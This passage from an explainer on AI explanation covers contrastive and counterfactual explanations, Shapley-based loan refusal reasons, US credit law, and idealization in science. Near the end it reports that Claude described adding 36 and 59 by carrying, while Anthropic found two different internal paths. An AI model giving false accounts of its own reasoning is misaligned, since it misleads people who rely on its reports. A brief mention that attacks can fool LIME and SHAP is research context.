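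If the explainer doesn't know which alternative the user expected, it has to guess. In medicine, the treatment that official guidelines recommend is a sensible guess, because a doctor who finds the AI's suggestion surprising probably expected the recommended treatment. Where no guidelines exist, developers can train a second model on people's past decisions to predict what a typical person would choose. With enough data, they could do this for a particular doctor.

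The normal course of events is another reasonable default. Miller reports an example from the philosopher Germund Hesslow, in which a barn catches fire after someone drops a lit cigarette in the hay. The fire also needed oxygen, but nobody would mention it, because other barns contain oxygen and don't burn down.

Many methods use the model's closest alternative as the foil, which may not be the one the person had in mind. For example, a system might diagnose pneumonia, rank bronchitis second, and give as its explanation that the chest X-ray shows a shadow, which bronchitis would not normally cause. But the doctor was thinking of heart failure, which can cause shadows too. The explanation correctly accounts for why the system chose pneumonia over bronchitis, but she wanted to know why it chose pneumonia over heart failure. If she doesn't notice the difference, she may rule out heart failure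 for no good reason.

### Explaining a likely mistake

Buçinca and colleagues tested whether explanations built on a predicted foil help people learn. Participants chose the best of seven exercises for each fictional person. One of them, Natalie, is 62 and inactive, wants stronger muscles and more flexibility, and enjoys indoor group activities. The AI suggests Pilates. An ordinary explanation lists everything that makes Pilates suitable for her, including its intensity and the group setting. In the contrastive explanation, participants read that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but that Pilates does more for flexibility.

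To predict the popular choice, the researchers trained a model on the answers of people who had worked without help. They simulated the AI to control its mistakes and set it to be right about 71 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for unaided people in earlier trials.

The team recruited 800 people online and kept 628 for the analysis, after removing people for reasons such as answering too fast. Each participant did five tasks alone, then 14 with one of five kinds of help, then five more alone. The results for the last five tasks take into account how well people did on the first five.

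| Help with the 14 middle tasks | Correct answers afterwards | How often people followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the participant's own first answer | 43% | 59% |
| Contrast with the predicted answer | 47% | 58% |

People who saw the predicted foil learned significantly more than those who saw ordinary explanations (p = 0.02), and were about as accurate while they had the AI's help. The evidence that the foil must be well chosen is weaker, because the difference between predicted and random foils was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). Buçinca and colleagues suggest that even a random exercise from the list suited most of the characters fairly well, whereas a random medical treatment would often be absurd and waste the doctor's attention.

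A contrast with the participant's own answer, which is the true foil, did no better than a contrast with a predicted foil. Participants who saw the true foil also felt less competent and less free in their choices than those who saw a predicted one.

None of the contrasts significantly reduced people's tendency to follow bad advice. This may be because the foil was an even worse choice whenever the AI was wrong. The experiment also tested what people had learned about exercise, but only shortly afterwards. It supports contrastive explanations as a way of teaching, but it did not test whether an explanation was faithful to a trained model.

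### Contrastive and counterfactual explanations

Buçinca and colleagues point out that people often confuse contrastive explanations with counterfactual ones. A contrastive explanation describes what separates two outcomes, while a counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the input that would have led to a different outcome.

Miller's insect program illustrates the distinction. The program answered "bee" rather than "fly" partly because it counted four wings instead of two. Changing only the number of wings would have produced the answer "unknown" rather than "fly", because the program has no category for an insect with a stinger and two wings. The distinction is less clear when there are only two possible outcomes, such as approval and refusal, because any change that removes one outcome produces the other.

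Wachter and colleagues say that a counterfactual explanation should ideally change the input as little as possible. But it isn't obvious whether $5,000 more income is a smaller change than two more years in the same job. They leave open how to measure the size of a change and suggest offering several different counterfactuals, chosen partly by what the person can change.

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) lists assumptions that such advice relies on, including that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do, that the feature matters only for this decision, and that the model will stay the same. If a borrower takes a better-paid job to raise her income, the model may then count her short time in the job against her. The lender may also have replaced the model by the time she applies again.

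A counterfactual that tells people how to get a better result next time may omit the main reason for the decision. It may then fail to serve the other two aims that Wachter and colleagues set, understanding the decision and contesting it. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with more than 10 risk points. An applicant has 11, of which 5 are for being under 25, 2 are for the size of the loan, and 4 are for smaller factors. The lender tells her that it would have approved a smaller loan. This is true and gives her recourse, but it leaves out her age, which counted more than twice as much as the loan size and which she would need to know about to contest the decision. Software that looks only for changes an applicant can make will always leave out age.

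A lender that offers recourse should therefore present it as advice and state the main reasons separately. To do that, it needs a way to decide which reasons are the main ones.

### A refused loan

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, construct a case where this is surprisingly hard. A lender's model predicts how likely an applicant is to default, and expresses the result in log-odds. These are the logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of no default, so higher log-odds mean a riskier applicant. Four factors count against this one:

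- A short credit history and high utilization, which means using a large share of the credit already available, add 4 to the log-odds when they occur together. Either of them alone adds nothing.
- Delinquency, meaning late payments, adds 3 on its own.
- Inquiries, which lenders make when someone applies for credit, add 2.5 on their own.

An increase of 4 in the log-odds multiplies the odds of default by about 55. All four factors together put the applicant's log-odds 9.5 above those of an approved applicant who has none of these problems.

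The lender can divide up this difference with baseline Shapley values. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) proposed the method, and *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) adapted it to loan refusals at the US bank Wells Fargo. The method starts from a single reference profile, here that of an applicant whom the model would approve, and switches one factor at a time to the refused applicant's value. Like SHAP, it averages each factor's effect over all possible orders, but SHAP starts from the model's average output.

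Four factors have 24 possible orders. In 12 of them, the short credit history comes after high utilization and adds 4. In the other 12, it comes before high utilization and adds nothing, so its average contribution is 2. The same is true of utilization. Delinquency and inquiries each add the same amount in every order.

| Factor | Baseline Shapley value | Fall in log-odds from correcting this factor alone |
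|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilization | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If the lender names the two factors with the highest values, its notice will cite delinquency and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the utilization would help the applicant more than correcting either cited factor. If her log-odds were 3.5 above the limit for approval, correcting her utilization alone would get her the loan, while removing the delinquency would not. And if the credit bureau had reported her utilization wrongly, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

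The Shapley values are still a reasonable measure of how much each factor contributed to the difference. They add up to 9.5, the difference they are meant to divide, whereas the right-hand column adds up to 13.5 because it counts the joint effect twice. But the applicant may be more interested in what would have changed the decision.

Ranking factors by what correcting each one would achieve also has problems. Suppose the model instead adds a single penalty of 4 if the applicant has a short credit history or high utilization, or both. She has both, so correcting only one changes nothing, and this ranking would give each a zero. Their baseline Shapley values would still be 2 each, because whichever factor comes first in an order is credited with the whole penalty. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the effects of single corrections cannot simply replace the Shapley ranking.

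*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) reaches a related result for counterfactual explanations in general. It shows that necessary reasons are concise but may not exist, while sufficient reasons always exist but there can be very many of them. With the single penalty, either factor is enough to trigger it, so neither is necessary.

Both problems come from listing factors one by one. In the original case, a lender could instead write "short credit history combined with high utilization." In the other case, it could add that fixing only one would not help. Nair and colleagues already treat strongly correlated features as a single factor. If the lender did the same with history and utilization, the pair would get a value of 4 and top the list. But a group can be too vague to be useful. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out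 that a high value for a group of features about revolving credit, such as credit cards, doesn't show whether the problem is high utilization, a high balance or a low limit.

### Choosing the reference profile

When a loan is refused, the foil is approval, but applicants with very different records can be approved. Nair and colleagues say their method works with any reference profile, and they discuss several. Lenders often choose a profile whose values are at or near the best possible. Another option is to use percentiles such as the median. A third is to use the point on the approval line closest to the applicant, which amounts to giving a counterfactual explanation.

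Their worked example uses simulated data on 50,000 customers and builds the comparison profile from the 75th percentile of each feature. The model gives this profile a 1.6 percent probability of default, far below the 25 percent limit. One refused applicant has a probability of 29.4 percent. The age of her oldest credit account accounts for about 60 percent of the difference in log-odds between her and the profile, and recent inquiries account for 31 percent.

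However, she missed approval by very little. Her log-odds are 3.24 above the reference profile's but only 0.22 above the limit. So about 93 percent of the gap that the explanation divides up is between a barely acceptable applicant and an excellent one.

The choice of comparison case can change which reason comes first. For example, a simple model might subtract 0.1 from the log-odds for each year of credit history and add 0.3 for each inquiry. It refuses an applicant with 2 years of credit history and 5 inquiries.

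| Reference profile | Due to credit history | Due to inquiries | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent: 20 years, 1 inquiry | 1.8 | 1.2 | Credit history |
| Just approved: 6 years, 2 inquiries | 0.4 | 0.9 | Inquiries |

Both rows correctly describe the same model and applicant. As *Conditional Weight of Evidence* notes, the fact that the values add up exactly doesn't show that the lender chose a suitable reference.

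Shanklin and colleagues favor a profile near the approval line. A refusal notice explains why the lender refused rather than approved, and should show the applicant where she fell short of qualifying. That seems right for this question, but it has drawbacks. Nair and colleagues warn that the approval line is an estimate, and that a different reference for each applicant may be hard to explain to customers. A single applicant near the line may also be unusual. *Conditional Weight of Evidence* deals with this by averaging over several approved profiles.

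Comparing an applicant with people who barely qualify can also hide her weaknesses. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows that a feature gets a value of zero if it is the same in the case and in the reference. If people who barely qualify tend to have high credit utilization, the explanation will leave out hers when it is equally high. The explanation is correct about why she was not among them, but it would be a poor guide if she wants to improve her credit in general. Whoever gives the explanation should at least say what kind of applicant the comparison uses.

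### What US law requires

In the United States, lenders have a legal duty to explain refusals. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires them to give the applicant the specific reasons or tell her that she has a right to them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes the official interpretation. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, these rules apply:

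- The reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant may not see what it has to do with creditworthiness. The example is "age of automobile".
- The regulation sets no number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
- The lender need not say how or why a factor counted against her. "Length of residence" is enough.

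The regulation also rules out some evasive answers. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a guide from the trade association America's Credit Unions, quotes the regulation's statement that a lender may not simply cite its internal standards or say that the applicant's score was too low.

The accuracy rule is a reason to choose baseline Shapley values over conditional ones. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* describes conditional Shapley values, which share credit among correlated features. A feature that the model ignores can then get as high a value as one that it uses, so a notice based on these values could name a factor that the lender never scored. Baseline Shapley values avoid this because switching an ignored feature doesn't change the score.

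But the law doesn't require recourse. An applicant who reads "length of credit history" doesn't learn whether she needs 6 years or 20.

The law has changed recently, though less for these notices than for other parts of lending law. In 2022 the CFPB said that the duty to give accurate reasons applies fully to complex algorithms. In a 2023 circular, it added that lenders using AI could not rely on the checklist of reasons in its sample forms if those reasons were inaccurate. It withdrew both documents in 2025, along with much other guidance. As Shanklin and colleagues note, the withdrawals did not change the statute or the official interpretation of the regulation.

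A new rule took effect on July 21, 2026. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, lists three main changes. The rule removes the "effects test", under which a practice could be unlawful because of its unequal results for different groups. It also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts special-purpose credit programs. Lenders must still give reasons, and they still may not treat applicants differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Congress required reasons partly to deter that kind of discrimination, on the theory that lenders who have to explain themselves are less likely to discriminate, but this works only if the reasons they give are the real ones.

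The official interpretation allows various ways of selecting reasons and gives two examples. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Shanklin and colleagues cite the first comparison to support using a reference near the approval line, but the regulation doesn't require that comparison.

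Neither example shows how to treat factors that matter only in combination, so it is unclear whether high utilization was a principal reason for refusing the applicant with four problems. Her lender could avoid the question by listing all four, which is no more than the CFPB considers helpful. If a lender's model finds a dozen problems, the lender has to decide whether "principal" means the largest share of the difference or the largest effect on the decision.

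## Decide what may be simplified

Any explanation short enough to read leaves out most of what happened inside a large model, and many explanations also misdescribe the part they cover. LIME, for example, presents a neural network as a short weighted sum, although the network does not compute its output that way. Anyone who gives or judges an explanation has to decide which omissions and inaccuracies are acceptable.

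### The charge that explanations must be wrong

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that explanations of black box models are not acceptable where a decision can take away people's freedom or harm their health. An explanation here means a second, simpler model meant to reproduce most of the behavior of a black box, a model that is secret or too complicated for anyone to follow. "Explanations must be wrong," Rudin writes. If the simple model reproduced the black box's behavior perfectly, nobody would need the black box, so the explanation of a black box that people do need must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the black box on 90 percent of cases is wrong about the other 10 percent, and people who can't tell which cases those are can't rely on it for any case.

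Agreement doesn't show that the two models work in the same way, either. Rudin imagines a model that uses age and criminal history, but not race, to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both are correlated with race, so a simple rule based on race could match the model's predictions fairly well. But it would be false to tell a judge that the model predicted an arrest because the prisoner is black. Rudin thinks the news organization ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that US courts use in parole and bail decisions. ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, with race as one of the inputs, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race.

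An analyst explaining a single decision can run both the original model and the simplified one on that person's record, so errors about other people need not matter. The more serious problem is that the two models may agree about that person for different reasons.

Rudin's argument doesn't apply to explanations that aren't meant to stand in for the model. An explanation of one decision can leave out almost everything about the model and still be true. For example, "A blood oxygen of 95 percent instead of 89 would have meant no flag" can be exactly true of the hospital's model.

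Rudin proposes replacing black boxes with models simple enough to read. A model with three rules, which use only age and the number of past crimes, predicts arrests as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. Rudin had not come across a high-stakes decision that required a black box. The case for readable models is most convincing when the data already come as meaningful features, such as age and income, and nobody has a readable model that can hold a conversation.

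Simple models can need explaining too. According to *No silver bullet*, the explanations people read off such models can be correct and still contain any number of unnecessary conditions. Suppose a lender uses a decision tree that first splits applicants by whether they are under 25, then refuses anyone in either group with a recent missed payment. A young applicant who traces her path through the tree will read that the lender refused her for being under 25 and missing a payment, even though her age made no difference.

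### What the proofs rule out

Mathematicians have since proved versions of Rudin's charge. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) shows that no description simpler than a model can match it on every input. The paper measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that reproduces the model's outputs. The result follows almost directly from this definition, because any program that matches the model on every input must be at least as long as the shortest one that does.

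Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, also consider how well the model performs. They prove that these four conditions cannot all hold at once:

- The system works in a complex environment, where no short program gives the right outputs.
- The system performs well.
- People can interpret the explanation of its behavior.
- The explanation is completely faithful.

Their proof rests on an inequality. Let x be an input, y the right output, Q(y | x) the probability that the model gives to y, and ℓ the length in bits of a completely faithful explanation of the model's behavior on x. Then

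−log Q(y | x) + ℓ + 2 log(ℓ + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c

C(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y when given x, and c is a constant that doesn't depend on the model, the input or the output. If the model performs well, it gives the right output a high probability, so the first term is small.

Suzuki and Wang call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the model's probability for every possible output. Given those probabilities, a standard coding method can identify the right output with about −log Q(y | x) more bits. Together, the explanation and these extra bits amount to a program that produces y from x, so their combined length can't be less than that of the shortest such program. The 2 log(ℓ + 1) term in the formula covers the bits needed to mark where the explanation ends. So if the shortest program is long and the model performs well,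 the explanation has to be long.

Suzuki and Wang leave interpretability undefined and assume only that an interpretable explanation must be short, which is hard to dispute. A model with a billion parameters, small by the standards of 2026, normally takes up 16 billion bits. Someone reading English day and night would read about 4 billion bits a year. The parameters are a completely faithful explanation, but nobody could read them all, let alone remember them.

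The assumption that the environment is complex is harder to check. Suzuki and Wang admit there is little hope of calculating C(y | x) for real tasks. Their evidence that it is large for language is that nobody produced good text by computer before large language models.

The theorem also rules out less than it might seem to. A program can always print the right output, so C(y | x) is never much greater than the length of that output. Suppose the right answer to a question has a complexity of 10,000 bits, and the model gives it a probability of 1 in 2^2,000. Ignoring the constant, the explanation needs nearly 8,000 bits, which is about 1,100 characters or 200 words, short enough for anyone to read. The minimum length becomes impractical only for long outputs such as books or images, and for a yes-or-no decision it is almost zero. "The software flags her" would count as a completely faithful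 explanation of what the hospital's system does with this patient, because it specifies the output, even though it gives no reason for the flag.

The constant also reflects an assumption about how much the reader knows. The program that interprets the explanation can contain knowledge of its own, and the bound gets weaker as that program gets longer. Readers who already know a lot about a system may therefore need a shorter explanation than the bound implies.

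Suzuki and Wang conclude that explainers should give up complete faithfulness and explain the parts of a model's behavior that matter for its use, and that regulators should plan accordingly. This is sensible, but the theorem can't identify those parts, and it doesn't cover explanations that are only partly faithful. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) offers a way to make the choice precise. It treats an explanation as a simpler stand-in for the model, used to answer a chosen set of causal questions, and judges it by its errors on them. An explanation for a doctor might have to be right about the effect of changing a patient's readings, but could be wrong about what would happen if the hospital retrained the model.

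### Useful falsehoods in science

Scientists have long used descriptions they know to be false. An idealization is a deliberate distortion that serves a purpose, so it goes further than leaving things out. *SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024) gives the example of the London Underground map, which draws winding tunnels as straight lines. The distortion doesn't matter to passengers, who only need to know where to change trains.

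A well-known scientific example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT. It relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of an amount n of gas, where R is a constant. One derivation assumes that gas particles never interact, which is false of every real gas.

Physicists can work out how much this matters with a more accurate equation, the virial expansion:

PV / nRT = 1 + B/v + C/v² + …

Here v is the volume of one mole of the gas. B reflects interactions between pairs of particles and C reflects interactions among three at a time, and both depend on the gas and its temperature. If every term after the 1 is negligible, the equation becomes the ideal gas law. For carbon dioxide at room temperature and normal atmospheric pressure, the term for pairs is about −0.5 percent, and the term for threes is less than a thousandth of a percent. If we squeeze the gas into a fiftieth of the volume, they grow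 to about −25 percent and 2 percent. So we can safely ignore interactions at low pressure, and we know roughly when they start to matter.

Sullivan contrasts this with a 2021 Dutch government model of nitrogen pollution. To save computing time, the model treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 kilometers, while nitrogen from farms could travel much farther. Suppose a nature reserve lies 8 kilometers from both a highway and a farm. The model would count the farm's nitrogen there but none of the highway's. The shortcut was later dropped because it put a disproportionate share of the blame on farms.

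A rule from the philosopher Michael Strevens accounts for the difference. You may distort only what makes no difference to the thing you are explaining. To find out what makes a difference, you start with a set of causes that together entail the outcome, and remove as many as you can while the rest still entail it. The causes you can't remove are the difference-makers. Interactions between particles make almost no difference to the pressure of a thin gas, so physicists may assume there are none. The distance that road pollution travels makes a large difference to who is responsible for the nitrogen in a reserve, so an explanation of who is responsible may not distort it.

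Another philosopher, Michael Weisberg, calls this practice minimalist idealization and distinguishes it from two others. In Galilean idealization, scientists simplify a problem because they can't yet handle the full version, and they expect to remove the distortion once they have better methods or faster computers. In multiple-models idealization, they keep several models that may contradict each other because no single model does everything they need. For example, chemists use two incompatible models of the bonds in molecules.

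AI explanations contain more than one kind of idealization. SHAP estimates its averages from samples, but a fast enough computer could calculate them exactly, so this simplification is close to Galilean idealization. Faster computers would not remove the need for LIME's weighted sum, because a more accurate formula would be harder to read.

### Must understanding rest on truths?

Strevens's rule is too strict for some successful models. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, takes an example from the philosopher Angela Potochnik. Vampire bats have to feed every night, and they regurgitate blood for others that fail to find food. Biologists have explained how this sharing could evolve by modeling it as a repeated game, in which bats that share with other sharers do better in the long run. The model assumes that bats meet only in pairs, reproduce asexually and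 belong to an infinite population.

Some of the things the model ignores make a difference, unlike the interactions in a thin gas. For instance, chance affects which traits spread in a real population. The biologists left it out because including it would have made the benefit of sharing harder to see.

Potochnik and Catherine Elgin conclude that falsehoods can themselves contribute to understanding. In their view, understanding is not factive, meaning it doesn't have to rest entirely on truths. Sullivan and Kareem Khalifa replied in 2019 that the false parts of an idealization are merely convenient, and that only the true parts contribute to understanding. For example, someone willing to work through the virial expansion can see its correction terms shrink at low pressure, and so learn that interactions between molecules don't matter there without pretending that they don't exist.

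Sullivan's 2024 paper is more favorable to idealization. It argues that the ideal gas law will always have a place in physics because, unlike the accurate equation, it separates what matters from what doesn't. Much of the disagreement is about whether making a pattern visible to a limited human mind counts as understanding or as convenience.

People who explain AI decisions can mostly avoid this question, because both sides expect a good idealization to convey something true. The bat example conveys that sharing benefits the bats over many nights. LIME's weights might convey that, for patients with readings close to this one's, a small drop in oxygen raises the score more than a small rise in heart rate does. On either view, an explainer needs to be able to say what truth a distortion conveys in order to defend it.

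*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) adds that a simplified account of a complex model can provide understanding as long as its users know where it departs from the truth. It accepts that such an account has to be partly false, and that a perfectly accurate one would be as opaque as the model. Páez is more permissive, and argues that an aid to understanding need not be a truthful representation, or even a statement. For example, a mechanical model of the solar system can show people why planets sometimes appear to move backward in the sky, even if they can't put the reason into words.

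The condition seems right for anyone who will act on the explanation. Physicists know that real particles interact, so they can tell when to stop using the ideal gas law. But a borrower who sees a bar chart of LIME weights probably doesn't know that the lender's model isn't a weighted sum.

### Fleisher's defense of simplified explanations

Fleisher uses these ideas to answer critics who call methods like LIME rationalizations. They argue that LIME's simple model can't provide much understanding because it computes something different from the black box and sometimes gives different outputs. Fleisher accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion, because the ideal gas law and the model of the bats differ from what they represent in the same ways and still provide understanding.

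According to Fleisher, LIME has three benefits of good idealizations. It simplifies, since a person could work out its weighted sum with pen and paper. It shows what doesn't matter. If LIME grays out everything in a photograph except the cat's face, the viewer learns that the background made no important difference. And it focuses on one pattern by considering only small changes to the input and ignoring large ones, which people are less likely to make.

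Fleisher treats these benefits as evidence, but not proof, that a distortion is an idealization. An explanation also has to be well supported, for instance by predicting what the model does. Fleisher concedes that today's explanations may often lack this support. LIME and SHAP sometimes disagree about which feature mattered most, and attacks can fool them. Fleisher defends such methods only against the charge that they could never work.

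It succeeds against that charge, but the comparison with physics has a weak point. Flagging works because a competent reader recognizes the false value as a deliberate fiction, and most people won't recognize a grayed-out background as one. They also can't tell whether LIME left a feature out because it made no difference or because only a large change to it would have mattered. Fleisher counts both as benefits of idealization, but the feature is irrelevant to the decision in the first case and relevant in the second.

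Even an accurate highlight can leave out too much. In an example from Rudin, the highlighted evidence that a picture showed a Siberian husky looked essentially the same as the highlighted evidence that it showed a transverse flute. The highlights show which parts of the picture the network used, but not why it classified the picture as a husky rather than a flute.

### The SIDEs framework

Sullivan objects that Fleisher shows only that methods like LIME aim at minimalist idealization, not that they achieve it. SIDEs ("separating idealizations from deceptive explanations") is a framework for checking whether they do, based on five features of an explanation.

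| Feature | What it covers | Example from the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the explanation is for | Helping the doctor decide which readings to recheck |
| Idealization practice | The way of simplifying, and the reasons for choosing it | Minimalist idealization |
| Ideals | The values behind that practice | Be brief, but keep every difference-maker |
| Rules | Tests of whether the explanation lives up to the ideals | The flag must survive without the features left out |
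| User-facing explanation | What the reader sees | "Flagged for low oxygen and ward. Other readings made no difference." |

Each feature has to be sound and fit with the others. A method could pass its tests and still fail if it answers a question the reader didn't have or the wording on the screen hides its limits.

The rules are the most original part. Sullivan turns Strevens's idea into three possible tests, with b for the black box and e for the model that explains it:

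- **Map.** The two models give the same output for every input, or b(x) = e(x) for all x.
- **Elimination.** Take the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant. Removing any set of them from the input leaves the black box's decision unchanged.
- **Prob.** One of the other tests succeeds with a probability above some threshold t.

Map is close to what researchers already measure when they report how often an explanation agrees with a model. It has the weakness Rudin pointed out, since a rule about race could reproduce every output of a model that never used race. Elimination tests the features themselves and can be applied to one decision at a time. Prob is less strict. A method whose explanations pass the elimination test for 900 of 1,000 patients meets a threshold of 0.85, even though the other 100 patients have bad explanations. Sullivan considers this good enough for developers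 looking for faults, but not for people who want to know the actual reason for a decision about them.

### Working through the elimination test

Suppose the hospital's model has ten input features. It gives every patient a starting score of 0.15, then adds 0.25 for low oxygen, 0.15 for a certain ward code, and a single 0.15 for a fast pulse, fast breathing or both. This patient has all four, and the other six features don't affect her score, so she scores 0.70, above the threshold of 0.60.

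An explanation that lists the two largest contributions will name oxygen and the ward. A Shapley calculation that compares her with a patient who has none of these problems splits the 0.15 for pulse and breathing equally, giving each only 0.075.

The explanation treats the remaining eight features as irrelevant. Each can be either removed or kept, which gives 2⁸ − 1 = 255 ways to remove at least one. The test requires the flag to remain in all 255 cases.

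An analyst who removed the eight features only one at a time would approve the explanation, because it passes all eight of those checks. If we remove either the patient's fast pulse or her fast breathing, the other keeps the score at 0.70. But if we remove both, the score falls to 0.55 and the flag disappears. Of the 255 sets of features we could remove, 64 contain both pulse and breathing, so the explanation fails 64 checks and passes 191.

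Adding "fast pulse or fast breathing" to the explanation solves the problem. That leaves six features and 63 sets, and the explanation passes every check.

Sullivan's formula doesn't specify what it means to remove a feature. The model needs a value for every input, so the analyst has to replace the feature's value with another, and the result depends on the replacement. Substituting an ordinary resting pulse and breathing rate will make the flag disappear, but substituting averages over emergency patients might not, because many of those patients breathe fast too. This is again the problem of choosing a reference profile.

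The test also can't show that the features in the explanation matter. An explanation that named all ten features would pass automatically, because it would leave nothing to remove. The analyst should also remove each named feature and see whether the decision changes. Here it does, since the score falls to 0.45 without the low oxygen and to 0.55 without the ward code.

The number of sets to check doubles with every feature that the explanation leaves out, so 30 such features give more than a billion sets. One check is enough if removing a feature can only lower the score. Removing all of them at once then gives the lowest possible score, and if the flag remains, removing fewer features won't change it. But in many models some features raise the score and others lower it, so removing all of them might change nothing while removing a few would reverse the decision. Models with a simple structure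 are easier, and *No silver bullet* reports that software can very quickly find correct explanations without unnecessary conditions for decision trees and similar lists of rules. For large neural networks, analysts will usually have to test a sample of sets and disclose that they did so.

### How current methods do

Sullivan finds that LIME and SHAP probably fail as minimalist idealizations. They don't pass the map test. In a 2019 comparison of several methods, the best agreed with the black box almost 85 percent of the time, and LIME often did worse. Sullivan knew of no experiment that had run the elimination test. But other researchers had built models for which LIME and SHAP failed to show the most important feature, which suggests that the two methods don't reliably pass this test.

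This verdict is somewhat harsh on LIME, which is meant to match a model only near one case. The evidence on elimination is also indirect, since a method that someone can fool with a specially built model may still work well on ordinary models. But that evidence puts the burden of proof on people who use these methods to explain important decisions.

Counterfactual explanations come from running the black box itself, but Sullivan points out that somebody still has to select a few from a great many, which implies a judgment about what matters. The main danger is using these explanations for the wrong purpose. An explanation of a model can leave out real-world connections between features, such as income and time in a job, if the model leaves them out too. Recourse, or advice on how to get a different decision, has to account for those connections, but Sullivan finds that most methods for producing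 it do not, and therefore fail.

Sullivan proposes giving up on a single explanation that meets every standard and instead using LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals together, as a case of multiple-models idealization. Each method then has to do less, and may not share the others' weaknesses. For example, attacks designed to fool LIME did not work against SHAP, although attacks designed for SHAP also affected LIME.

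Nobody has a good rule for combining explanations from different methods when they conflict, and some experiments suggest that seeing several explanations at once confuses people. Sullivan therefore thinks that using several methods may be useful only to engineers and auditors. Chemists can work with two models of the chemical bond because they know what each is good for, but a patient given three charts doesn't know what each chart is good for.

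Sullivan also considers whether AI researchers have invented a new kind of idealization. Scientists usually ignore the details of particular cases to find a general pattern, whereas LIME distorts the general pattern to describe one case. That may be legitimate, but someone has to show why, and calling it a new kind of idealization doesn't do that.

### From the model to the world

Scientists often explain a model to learn about the thing it predicts. A simplification that is harmless when describing the model may then mislead them about the world, and even an explanation with no errors may mislead them. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly reliable model still can't show by itself how a phenomenon works.

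They reason that neither quality depends on how the phenomenon works. Scientists measure reliability by comparing a model's predictions with what happened, and faithfulness by comparing an explanation with the model. A model could therefore predict reliably and be explained faithfully without working the way the phenomenon does. Ancient astronomers, for example, predicted the positions of the planets quite well by supposing that the planets moved on circles upon circles around the earth. If a neural network did the same, a faithful explanation of it would describe those circles, even though the planets don't move on them.

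More detail about the network wouldn't supply the missing information. Oh and Jin say that an account of the network's internal circuits is more informative than a list of important features, but only about the network. The missing information has to come from another source, such as an established theory, similar systems whose workings are already known, or experiments on the phenomenon itself.

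Oh and Jin do allow that faithful explanations can suggest how a phenomenon might work. Even a suggestion needs some outside support, because the explanation may reflect a quirk of the training data rather than a real clue. If the hospital's model predicts blood clots well and relies on the ward code, researchers have a reason to look into that ward. They may find that something about the care there causes clots, or only that the ward takes the sickest patients.

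## Explain a mechanism that has no human equivalent

A model can reach a familiar answer by a method that no person uses. For example, Claude's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 was the standard method of carrying the 1, but Anthropic found two parallel paths inside the network. Claude's explanation is short and easy to follow, though false. Being false is not enough reason to reject it, since physicists also explain gases with assumptions they know to be false. Whether to reject it depends on how the false part affects the person who relies on it.

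### Two ways to add 36 and 59

One path estimates the size of 36 + 59. Activation patterns for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a pattern for a sum near 92. The other path handles only the last digits, and works like a memorized table in which 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5. Together the paths give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5. Most people have memorized the same table, but they would carry the 1 rather than use a rough estimate to get the tens digit.

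An idealization is harmless if it distorts only details that don't matter to the question. For a method of calculation, we can check whether the simplified account predicts the answers and errors the method actually produces.

| Case | Schoolbook method | Two parallel paths |
|---|---|---|
| 36 + 59, no mistake | 95 | 95 |
| 36 + 59, typical mistake | 85, from a forgotten carry | 85 or 105, from a poor estimate |
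| 32 + 57, typical mistake | None, since there is no carry to forget | 79 or 99, from a poor estimate |
| 36 + 59, with the last-digit pattern for 1 + 1 swapped in | 82 | 92 |

Both accounts predict the same right answer, and they share one possible wrong answer. If the rough path gave 88 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85, which is also what a pupil gets by forgetting to carry. But an estimate that was too high would give 105, which a forgotten carry can't explain. The pupil should also make few mistakes on sums that need no carry, while the network should be no less likely to get those wrong than other sums.

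The last row describes an experiment that could distinguish between the accounts. If a network carried, swapping in the pattern for 1 plus 1 would remove the carried 1, and the answer would drop to 82. If it made an independent estimate, the answer would stay near 92. Anthropic's researchers made a similar swap in another setting. Claude uses its pattern for 6 and 9 to date articles in the journal *Polymer*, whose volume 36 appeared in 1995, 36 years after 1959. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. This confirms that the pattern sets the last digit, but it doesn't settle whether the model carries, because adding 9 and 9 also produces a 1 to carry.

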